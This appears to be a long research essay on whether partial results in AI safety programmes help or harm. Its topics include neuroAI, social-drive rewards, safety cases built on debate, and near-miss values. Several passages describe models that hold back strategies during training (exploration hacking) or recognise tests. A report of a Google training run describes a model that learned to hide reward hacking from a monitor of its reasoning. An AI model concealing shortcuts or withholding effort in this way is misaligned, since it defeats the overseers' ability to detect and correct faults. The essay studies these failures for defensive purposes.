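Models of the senses are closer to being useful. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the tiny changes to images that fool classifiers don't fool people or other primates. If researchers could copy whatever makes animal vision robust, developers could use it without emulating the rest of the brain.

The first step is a *sensory digital twin*, a network that learns to predict how an animal's neurons will respond to what the animal sees. It has a shared core, which processes the image, and a separate readout for each neuron. In a 2025 *Nature* paper on the mouse visual cortex, Wang and colleagues trained a core on recordings of about 66,000 neurons from eight mice watching videos. With this core, a model trained on 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse predicted responses as well as a model trained only on 76 minutes of recordings from that mouse.

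The roadmap fits a formula to results of this kind. The share of a neuron's predictable response that a model captures after recording time *t* is roughly

$$R^2_{\text{core}}\;\sigma\!\left(a\log t + b\log R^2_{\text{core}} + c\right),$$

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. *R*²<sub>core</sub> is the most that the core can ever capture. If it is 0.6, no amount of extra recording from a new animal will take the model past 60 per cent, so researchers have to improve the core by pooling data from many animals. The roadmap estimates that capturing 80 per cent takes about 8 hours of recording in the mouse's primary visual cortex, and about 26 hours in a higher visual area of a macaque. Good digital twins of some visual areas therefore look feasible.

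Transferring an animal's robustness to a classifier is harder. According to the roadmap, nobody was known as of 2024 to have trained a network purely to imitate neurons at scale and then attacked it. Several groups had used recordings to adjust ordinary classifiers. One based the first stage of a classifier on recordings from 102 macaque neurons and reported a gain of 37 per cent in accuracy under strong attack. But most of these studies compared their networks with undefended ones. The more relevant comparison is with adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacks.

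The roadmap made that comparison in a simulation, with a small robust network standing in for the brain. With the least training data, a student network that learned only the correct labels was right 45 per cent of the time under attack. One that also learned to match the robust network's internal activity was right 62 per cent of the time, and one trained adversarially was right 68 per cent of the time. Adding activity matching to adversarial training improved accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a developer might gain as much by doubling the computation. Real brain recordings are noisy, and in a second test, noise in the copied activity reduced the benefit of matching and eventually removed it.

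So some people would use this partial result, but they already have something better. Even a perfect copy of human vision would prevent only mistakes of perception, and it would also help an AI with harmful aims see more clearly.

### The circuits behind social drives

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to copy something more closely related to aims. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up roughly 96 per cent of the brain, starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives and reflexes and sends the rewards that shape learning. According to Byrnes's *Two subsystems*, squirrel and human cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, but a squirrel's brainstem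 might reward burying nuts while a human's might reward high social status.

If this is right, engineers could give an AI human-like motives by writing a suitable reward function, without copying anything a particular person has learned. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes starting from two innate rewards. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of you. Over time, approval reward develops into pride and a wish to follow social norms. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them.

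Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to a table and drug them. Approval reward is meant to prevent this by making the AI also care about being honest and respecting people's wishes.

It is hard for the steering subsystem to detect when to give these rewards. A simple circuit can detect sugar on the tongue, but the learning subsystem has to acquire the concept "my friend is happy", and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), also by Byrnes, calls this a symbol grounding problem and sketches how the brain might solve it. In an AI, programmers might use interpretability tools to find the concept and connect it to the reward. This is one way partial results from two moonshots could support each other.

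Byrnes describes several ways the plan could fail. The AI might care about too few beings, or about so many that it spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its honesty might depend on a slight fear of being caught, which would disappear once it was far more powerful than people. It might also shift social norms towards maximum pleasure so gradually that it never seemed to break one. Byrnes thinks pride in being honest could survive a large difference in power, but only under certain conditions. Byrnes's favourite version is an AI that loves working out the truth and telling people about it, though Byrnes expects even this to fail and considers the other options worse.

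An account of the steering subsystem could be useful for safety on its own, because producing it doesn't require scanning a whole brain. According to the 2026 memo, which is otherwise sceptical about emulation, insights into reward circuits would arrive long before a finished emulation. But the account would need an AI to apply it to, and Byrnes assumes that somebody has already built one that learns as the brain does. Today's language models first learn by imitating text, so it is less clear how much a human-like reward function would shape their character.

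### Do values sit in a separable part of the brain?

One objection is that no part of the brain contains a person's values, because they develop as innate drives interact with a body, a culture and decades of experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that even identical twins can lead very different lives. If the objection is right, an AI with human drives but a different upbringing could end up with values that no human has. It would also have to learn ideas such as fairness, which a map of the hypothalamus wouldn't contain.

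Byrnes replies that the source of human values can be separated, even if the finished values can't. An adult's learned knowledge is too complicated to understand directly, so researchers should study the drives, the learning algorithm and the experiences that produced it. The division has some indirect support. The roadmap reports that most of the genetic variety among the brain's cell types lies below the cortex, probably in steering regions. We would expect this if those regions contain many specialised circuits, while the cortex repeats a general design for learning.

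The reply gives a reason to study the steering subsystem, but Byrnes accepts that a description of the drives would be only part of a recipe, and that the same drives may produce different behaviour in an AI without a human childhood. Researchers could investigate how large the difference is before anyone builds a powerful system. In 2019 Sarma and colleagues proposed simulating worms, flies and zebrafish, along with their bodies and surroundings, partly to study how values emerge. Such experiments could show whether similar drives lead to similar goals in different environments, though simple animals would reveal little about pride or honesty.

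### Training AI on brain recordings

Another proposal is to fine-tune AI models on recordings of people's brains. When people rate a model's answers, their ratings show what they prefer but not how they decided. A brain recording might contain traces of how they decided, including reasons they find hard to explain, such as why they distrust someone.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes one encouraging result, in which Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three kinds of speech model on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models then relied less on basic features of the sound and did better at tasks that depend on meaning. In the experiment most closely related to safety, researchers fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, perhaps because they had too little data. According to the paper, there was no known clear success directly relevant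 to safety as of 2024.

Asking people questions or observing their behaviour is also an alternative to recording their brains. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, and many other kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10. The best speech decoder in the roadmap's survey, which used implanted electrodes, reached 13.3 bits per second, and the best brain scanner reached about 7. Behaviour is also far cheaper to collect. For example, researchers have asked people to judge which images are most alike, then used the answers to make vision models more reliable on unfamiliar data. So brain recordings are probably worth their cost only for information that people can't express. For much of the rest, better psychology experiments may be the useful partial result.

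### Copying human steps of reasoning

Engineers could also copy how people reason without copying any neurons. In 2023 the AI company Conjecture proposed *cognitive emulation*, building systems that reason in human-like steps so that people can follow their reasoning and predict their limits. The closest proposal in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* is a *cognitive architecture*, a formal model of how a mind represents the world, updates its beliefs and chooses what to do. Its modules have clear interfaces, so an auditor can check each one separately.

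Researchers have so far built such architectures by hand, for narrow tasks. The roadmap proposes to learn them from large experiments on human behaviour. One model would predict what people do, a second would turn a description of a task into a readable program, and a third would run that program efficiently. The roadmap argues that this is feasible with existing technology, but reports no finished system.

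This approach may be more useful than emulation if only partly completed, because one readable module could be useful in an otherwise ordinary AI. If a company used such a module to decide whether an AI agent may make a payment, an auditor could read its rules even if the project never produced a complete mind. However, under the roadmap, these programs could call on language models for some steps. The auditor could then follow the program but not the reasoning inside those steps, where the difficult decisions might be made. Human-like reasoning also isn't always safe, since people deceive and manipulate one another.

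### Could partial emulation produce other AI first?

Bostrom worried that research towards emulation would, before it succeeded, reveal enough about the brain for somebody to build a brain-inspired AI without any person's values. Partial success would then bring forward the danger that the full goal was meant to avoid. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also concludes that the research does more harm than good, although it expects a finished emulation to be mostly aligned.

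Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Understanding the learning subsystem could help people build a capable AI, while understanding the steering subsystem could help them give it good motives. The danger is greatest if people understand the learning subsystem without understanding the steering subsystem. In Byrnes's scenario, the first brain-like AI pursues its reward ruthlessly, and other groups can build their own within a year or two at most.

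The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. The leading systems of 2026 are language models that draw little on detailed brain maps, so Bostrom's worry is weaker than when he raised it in 2014. But an average of one day could include a small chance of a discovery that brings advanced AI forward by much more. A research director who takes that chance seriously could map the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. That order would also produce the partial result most likely to be useful for safety.

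## How can unfinished results be combined into an argument that a system is safe?

None of the partial results described so far would by itself make a highly capable AI system safe. A developer can still use them as evidence in a safety case, which may be strong enough to justify a limited use of the system even if it doesn't justify the use the developer wanted.

The developer starts with a *top claim* about one system in one use, such as "this AI can run our help desk without causing serious harm". They split it into sub-claims, and keep splitting until each is small enough to support with a proof, an experiment or other evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation with two further elements. A *side-claim* explains why a set of sub-claims is enough to establish the claim above it. A *defeater* is a possible fact that would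 undermine the evidence, for example that a model behaved well in a test because it recognised the test. If nobody has evidence for a sub-claim yet, the developer leaves the space for that evidence empty.

A component guarantee can fill one of these boxes, but the assumptions behind it then become sub-claims that need evidence of their own.

### Two sub-claims out of four

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to control patients' drug pumps for any drug. The top claim in its safety argument is that this will not cause serious harm, and four sub-claims support it.

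| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The pump never exceeds a maximum rate set by a pharmacist | Engineers have proved it |
| A nurse checks each patient every hour and disconnects the AI if the dose is wrong | Ward records show it |
| The AI chooses the right dose for nearly every patient | None for children |
| The AI will still do so after software updates | None |

The hospital cannot conclude that the AI is safe, or even half safe. The first two sub-claims limit how large an overdose can be and how long an error can last, but some drugs could kill a patient within those limits.

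The hospital could use the AI for a mild painkiller instead. Even if the AI always chose the worst possible dose, the patient would receive at most the maximum rate for an hour. The hospital would need one new sub-claim, that neither an hour at the maximum rate nor an hour without the drug does lasting harm. The second half is easy to forget because the pump's limit prevents only overdoses. If pharmacologists can establish both halves, the narrower case is complete, and it does not depend on the AI's skill or aims.

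Evidence rarely makes a sub-claim certain. If δᵢ is the chance that sub-claim *i* is false, the chance that all *n* sub-claims are true is at least

$$1 - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n),$$

whether or not they tend to fail together. If the hospital is 95 per cent sure of each of the three sub-claims in the painkiller case, it can be at least 85 per cent sure of all three. In the original case it has no basis for δ₃ or δ₄, so the formula gives no useful limit. Even if it were 95 per cent sure of all four, it could count on only 80 per cent, which is poor for a drug pump.

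### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for a much harder problem. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company slightly better than people do. The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable harm, for example by faking results to sabotage the company's research. People cannot tell whether the agent is honest just by reading its work, so the developers train it through debate.

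In debate, two AIs argue about an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and the winner receives the reward. The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose one AI has written a long program and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI defends the function step by step. The second replies that one step relies on a library that behaves differently in the version the company uses. The judge then only has to look up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

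The sketch has four key claims. The table shows what kind of evidence would support each claim and the main gaps when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch in May 2025.

| Key claim | Theory | Experiment or observation | Open in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that good players exist and need only a realistic amount of computation | Signs that further training no longer improves play | Whether training finds those players, and whether the agent holds back |
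| An agent that plays well gives correct answers, with few exceptions | A proof about the rules of the debate | Trial debates that measure the judges' mistakes | Whether small errors can overturn a conclusion, and how often judges share a bias |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | Results on continued training | Checks that the training continues as planned | What to do where a few errors could be disastrous |
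| So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | A calculation from the error rate | Experts' analysis of how sabotage might happen | Whether slow, subtle sabotage would escape notice |

The largest gap in the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it would prefer people not to know. Buhl and colleagues had no reliable way to rule this out. Among other things, they suggested using heuristic explanations of the kind ARC seeks to predict whether training stopped because the agent had run out of better strategies or because it had avoided them. A partial result from one moonshot could then support a claim in a safety case built on another method.

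The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check the agent's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead use an imaginary debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end, because it is easier to reason about than the truth. A proof can show that a real debate, which follows only one branch, reaches nearly the same answers. Somebody still has to show that the imaginary debate finds the truth. It might not, because a researcher's sense of which project is promising may be right but impossible to defend step by step. A debater could also use one word in different senses in two branches, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice.

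Experiments had given this claim limited support. Debate had helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when judges and debaters had much the same information. Most experiments used a single dataset and short, simple debates.

The last two claims apply only where the stakes of each decision are low. If one decision can do at most £50 of damage, and developers retrain the agent after every 100 decisions, the agent can do at most £5,000 of damage before they correct it. Buhl and colleagues treat the calculation for the fourth claim as straightforward, but the same average error rate can produce very different risks of sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes five bad actions in one project, each project involves 1,000 actions, and one action in 1,000 is bad. If the bad actions are independent, about 0.4 per cent of projects will contain five or more. An agent that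 takes five bad actions in every fifth project and none in the others has the same average error rate, but it can sabotage 20 per cent of its projects. The fourth claim therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

### What the debate theorem promises

The proof of the second claim has to account for *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into four ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range does, but cannot tell which one to challenge.

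*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the mistake. A *prover* splits its answer into sub-claims, and an *estimator* estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

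If exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each a 25 per cent chance. The prover does not know which range it is either, so on average it gains nothing by calling any of these estimates too high or too low.

The theorem has two parts. On nearly all questions, an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least a certain amount on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings without needing vastly more computation. If *c* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, the two limits are

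$$\text{honest prover} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}, \qquad \text{any prover} \le \frac{c}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta.$$

Here *d* is the number of levels in the argument, and η is an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If a conclusion has three sub-claims, ρ is 3 when it needs all three to be true and 1.5 when it needs any two, because two sub-claims must then be wrong before the conclusion can be.

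In an argument with five levels, if ρ is 1.5, an honest prover earns at least 0.088, and a prover that is right 80 per cent of the time earns at most 0.070 plus η. Training can reward honesty as long as η is well below the difference between 0.088 and 0.070. If ρ is 3, the difference is 64 times smaller, so η must be 64 times smaller too, and the proof's limit on the estimator's size becomes 4,096 times larger. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, such as whether a drug works, but not long mathematical proofs in which every step matters. A computer can often check such proofs directly.

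The theorem applies to a real agent only if the prover knows the answer to every sub-claim it might have to defend, the prover has an argument that is not too fragile, and the people who answer the final questions are right. Training must also have brought both players close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently. The agent then answers correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, provided the conditions on the prover's knowledge and on fragility almost never fail. In the five-level example with ρ at 1.5, each may fail on at most about 0.09 per cent of questions.

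The consequences depend on which of these conditions fails. If the only available arguments are fragile, an honest prover may lose but a dishonest one still cannot benefit, so the method becomes less useful but no less safe. But if the judges share a bias, training can reward wrong answers.

The theorem also leaves the first key claim open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing how to build one, but nobody can carry out the procedure because every step requires the true answers. Ordinary training may or may not find such an estimator.

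The proof has changed since Buhl and colleagues relied on it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's current authors, found that the definition of fragility in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof, so the theoretical part of the second claim is better supported than it was in 2025. Nobody yet knows how many real research questions have arguments that are robust enough, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the full safety case still has many other holes.

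### How METR judged a real case

AI companies already publish arguments of this kind about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that its models are probably not hiding any strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

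Anthropic supports this second claim with four pieces of evidence, none of which it considers strong enough by itself. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones each indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the training the new models received each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

The strength of the four together depends on how independent they are. Suppose somebody starts with even odds that a model is aligned, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces leave about a 1 per cent chance of misalignment. If all four repeat the same observation, the chance is 25 per cent. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That could weaken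 both the assessment of the new models and the reassurance drawn from experience with earlier ones.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

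So the argument held up mainly because the models, like the drug in the painkiller case, could not do enough damage. An argument from limited capabilities stops working once the models improve. The safety case will then have to depend more on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers did not think was strong enough for that.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

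In other reviews, METR also assesses a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR used much more private information in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

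### Does one empty box make the whole case worthless?

If a safety case lacks support for a necessary claim, it provides no support for its intended use. For example, if a debater may be holding back its best arguments, a developer can learn little about it from a theorem about well-played debates, even if the proof is sound. Buhl and colleagues accept this, and say that nobody could make a strong argument from their safety case sketch with current techniques.

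The sketch was written partly to identify missing evidence, and it became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. The sketch turned a general worry about whether debate works into narrower questions that different researchers can pursue separately. For example, the corrected definition of fragility gives experimenters something specific to look for in real arguments.

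Buhl and colleagues also see value in narrower uses. Under careful conditions, an early and only slightly superhuman system might do alignment research where a few mistakes cause little damage, and that research might help with more dangerous systems later. They do not expect the same safety case to cover those later systems, because its last two claims fail when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Several flawed arguments may also combine like overlapping layers of protection if they are independent.

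*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from March 2026, objects that alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a system after it has been built, while engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. If developers worked this way, they would find many of the gaps in their evidence while they could still change the design. They could then look for the missing evidence, or choose a design or a use that does not need it, as the hospital did when it settled for a mild painkiller.

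## When does partial success do harm?

Partial success does harm when people respond to it by taking larger risks, when it teaches a model to hide its faults, when it gives a powerful system almost the right values, or when it uses up effort that the full goal needed. Google measured a model hiding its faults in a training run it described in 2026, but the case for the other dangers rests mostly on argument. A partial result can also help people build more capable AI, though so can most alignment research, whether or not it is designed for partial success.

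### Trusting a result too far

The hospital in the previous section had good reason to use its AI for a mild painkiller. But a manager who hears only that engineers have "proved the pump safe" might use the AI for morphine too, even though morphine could kill a patient at an infusion rate that the proof allows.

Even without such a mistake, a result that makes each use safer can raise the total risk by encouraging more use. If it removes a share *s* of the risk from each use, and the number of uses grows by a factor *g*, the total risk rises whenever

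$$g > \frac{1}{1-s}.$$

A safeguard that removes 40 per cent of the risk per use therefore raises the total risk if use grows by more than two-thirds. If it removes 90 per cent, use has to grow more than tenfold before the total rises. The formula assumes that the new uses are no more dangerous than the old ones, which understates the risk in the morphine case.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

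A partial result could also bring forward the release of a dangerous system. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI's release while it looks unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow a release while it is unsolved. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

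Dai's examples of legible problems include a chatbot that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists on request. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because most people will not recognise a good example as a real problem. Dai's list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the concentration of power after AGI and the danger that AIs will be poor at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research.

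The argument depends on whether leaders would really wait. Suppose that releasing AI with a legible problem unsolved adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that research lowers the risk from illegible problems by 2 points a year. A team can solve the legible problem three years sooner than anyone else would. If leaders would have waited for a solution, the team's success brings the release forward by three years and adds 6 points of risk. If they would have gone ahead anyway, it removes 10 points. With *w* as the chance that they would have waited, the expected change in risk is

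$$6w - 10(1-w) = 16w - 10.$$

On these made-up numbers, the team does harm only if *w* is above about 63 per cent.

Several readers thought leaders were unlikely to wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problems that do delay a release. The argument is then still valid, but there may be few such problems.

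Another reader discussed Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's essay. The reader thought Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre document describing its intended behaviour, so if Carlsmith improved that document, the model would be safer and would come out no sooner. The reader also argued that problems become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then experiment on them, so the best time to work on a danger may be just before it arrives.

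John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid a clear improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that people could defend building more capable AI in the same way, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. Wentworth worried instead that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. The main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This removes faults that raters notice, but it can also reward the model for faults they miss.

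Dai's argument is strongest against a result that satisfies a regulator or a company board without revealing anything new about the system. It is much weaker against a method that exposes hidden faults, such as an audit that finds a secret objective, because this makes an illegible problem legible. One reader similarly argued that if attackers keep breaking defences against misuse, publishing the failures strengthens the case for caution.

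The remedy is to publish a result's limits alongside it, in words that the person approving a release can act on. For the drug pump, the engineers could write that their proof establishes an upper limit on how fast a drug flows, but doesn't ensure that the patient gets enough or support use with morphine. They should also mention any danger that their specification leaves out. This makes an honest misunderstanding less likely, though it won't stop a leader who is determined to go ahead.

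### Training a model against an imperfect detector

Suppose a detector raises an alert on some of a model's bad actions. The rate of alerts is

$$a = m \times d,$$

where *m* is how often the model misbehaves and *d* is the share of misbehaviour that the detector catches. If developers penalise the model for each alert, training will push *a* down, but it can do so by lowering either *m* or *d*. A model that misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of cases, sets off alerts in 9 per cent of tasks. If the alerts fall to 0.9 per cent, the model may now misbehave a tenth as often, or it may misbehave as much as before and hide nearly all of it. A perfect detector would not have this problem, because the only way to avoid an alert would be to behave well.

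Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes measurements of this effect. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, in which the model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google later analysed the run, which was not part of any model it released.

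Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring only those words would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

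Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's comparison with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account. In that run, words associated with shortcuts stayed about equally common throughout. So the penalty probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts, though the comparison doesn't show whether it also caused the extra shortcuts. A small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. A model with that skill might learn concealment more easily.

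A little training against a monitor of an agent's written reasoning can help, but a developer can't tell from the monitor's alerts when to stop. In earlier experiments with coding agents, light training of this kind made the agents more capable and better behaved, and they learned to hide their intentions only when the training went further. Alerts fall whether the agents are behaving better or hiding their intentions. Google could see what had happened because it had a separate way to recognise shortcuts, by looking at the solutions.

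It is safer to keep the detector out of training altogether. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalty in this run was an accident, so a policy against penalising reasoning is not enough. The software that scores a model should have no access to the reasoning. The same precaution makes sense for tools that read a model's internal activity. Developers can still use alerts to look for the cause of a fault.

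Keeping a detector out of training doesn't completely remove the pressure towards models that evade it. A developer may discard any version of a model that sets off an alert and train another. If every version has the same fault and the detector misses it one time in 20, it will take 20 attempts on average to produce a version that passes, and that version will still have the fault. Developers should therefore report how many versions they rejected, and keep at least one test that they use only on the final version.

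### Giving a system almost the right values

A system with almost the right values could produce a worse outcome than one whose values have nothing to do with people. The standard example of the second kind is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone, but it would have no interest in making anyone suffer. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes a "near miss" in which the designers tell an AI to create beings like humans and give them good lives, but describe a good life incorrectly, so the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures.

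The simplest way for partial success to do harm is through a reversed sign. Suppose an AI contains a perfect formula *V* for everything people value, but an error makes it maximise −*V*. It would then produce whatever people consider worst, and a more accurate formula would make the result worse. Something similar has happened with written advice. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. The nearly correct reply did more damage than gibberish would have done.

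Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, concludes that the risk of an AI narrowly missing human values is highest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect research. With no research, nobody aims an AI at human values, so a near miss is very unlikely, and with perfect research the AI has the intended values. A programme that stops in between may therefore have increased the risk. Nobody knows where the field is now in this range.

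Near misses matter mainly for programmes that try to give an AI values, such as whole-brain emulation or Byrnes's plan to give an AI human-like social drives. A proof that an AI cannot leave its computer, or a tool that detects lies, does not give the AI any values. Gloor adds that if emulation comes first, later AI is more likely to resemble a brain, which makes human-like values and near misses more likely.

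### How far the near-miss argument depends on values

How much a near miss should count against a programme depends on how bad suffering is compared with how good a flourishing future would be. Give human extinction a value of 0, the best future 100, and a near miss −*L*. Suppose a partial result makes the best future 5 percentage points more likely and a near miss 0.1 points more likely, both at the expense of extinction. Its expected value is

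$$0.05 \times 100 - 0.001 \times L = 5 - 0.001L,$$

which is negative only if *L* is above 5,000. The near miss would have to be more than 50 times as bad as the best future is good. Some people who give priority to preventing suffering would accept that ratio, while someone who thinks the worst future about as bad as the best is good would support the work. The probabilities are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones.

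Tomasik gives a calculation for people whose main aim is to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. Preventing all of it would remove one unit of suffering, but a sign error could add nearly a million. Building concern about suffering into an AI would then do harm on average if the chance of a sign error were greater than about one in a million. Someone who wants to create more happiness has much to gain and little to lose, because happiness is also rare compared with what is possible. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern about suffering is harmful overall.

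It is also uncertain whether a near miss would be worse than a complete miss. Gloor lists ways an AI with unrelated goals could cause suffering as a side effect, such as running detailed simulations of evolution or using worker programs that can suffer. An AI with almost human values might at least avoid the worst forms of pain. These comparisons depend on computer programs being able to suffer. The sign error also requires an AI that maximises an explicit formula, and today's language models do not contain one.

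Even fully meeting an alignment target may not be enough to prevent harm. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (2026) argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make the flaws in those values permanent. If this is right, closeness to current human values is not a reliable measure of safety.

People do not have to settle these questions before taking precautions that require little effort. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that many value systems share an interest in preventing suffering on a vast scale. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page written for the website Arbital, proposes keeping the design of an AGI far from any design whose outcome would be worse than quick extinction. A first AGI should therefore not contain an explicit formula for everything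 people value unless its designers are sure that it will follow the formula correctly. This makes the first systems less ambitious, because they cannot aim directly at the best future without the formula, but designers could add more to later systems.

Gloor suggests two further measures. Researchers could first solve the problems behind the worst near misses, so that further progress is less likely to lead to one. They could also give an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. A drone's backup controller works in a similar way, but a backup goal is harder to build because people with different values would have to agree on the checks and the backup would have to take over at the right time.

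### When an early product takes over the programme

A usable early result can also draw staff and money away from the full goal. Users report faults and ask for new features, and the researchers who built the product are best able to help them. Funders can see what the product does but may have to take progress on the full goal on trust. One reader of Dai's essay observed that legible problems attract more funding than illegible ones, and admitted that it is hard to tell which researchers working on illegible problems are doing anything worthwhile. Dai warns of "natural institutional and personal momentum", which can keep an organisation working on a problem after other work has become more valuable.

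There is little direct evidence of how often partial success does harm. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its full goal partly because ambitious work had produced disappointing results, not because a successful product had taken up its time. An early seL4 result brought in money by helping to persuade DARPA to fund HACMS.

An example shows how both effects could work. Suppose the full goal takes 40 person-years of work, so ten researchers would reach it in four years. If three of them move to supporting an early product, the other seven need 5.7 years. If the product also attracts money for five more researchers to work on the full goal, the resulting team of twelve needs 3.3 years. The result depends on whether the new money comes with conditions, since a company that pays for better monitoring may not want to pay for a theory of neural networks.

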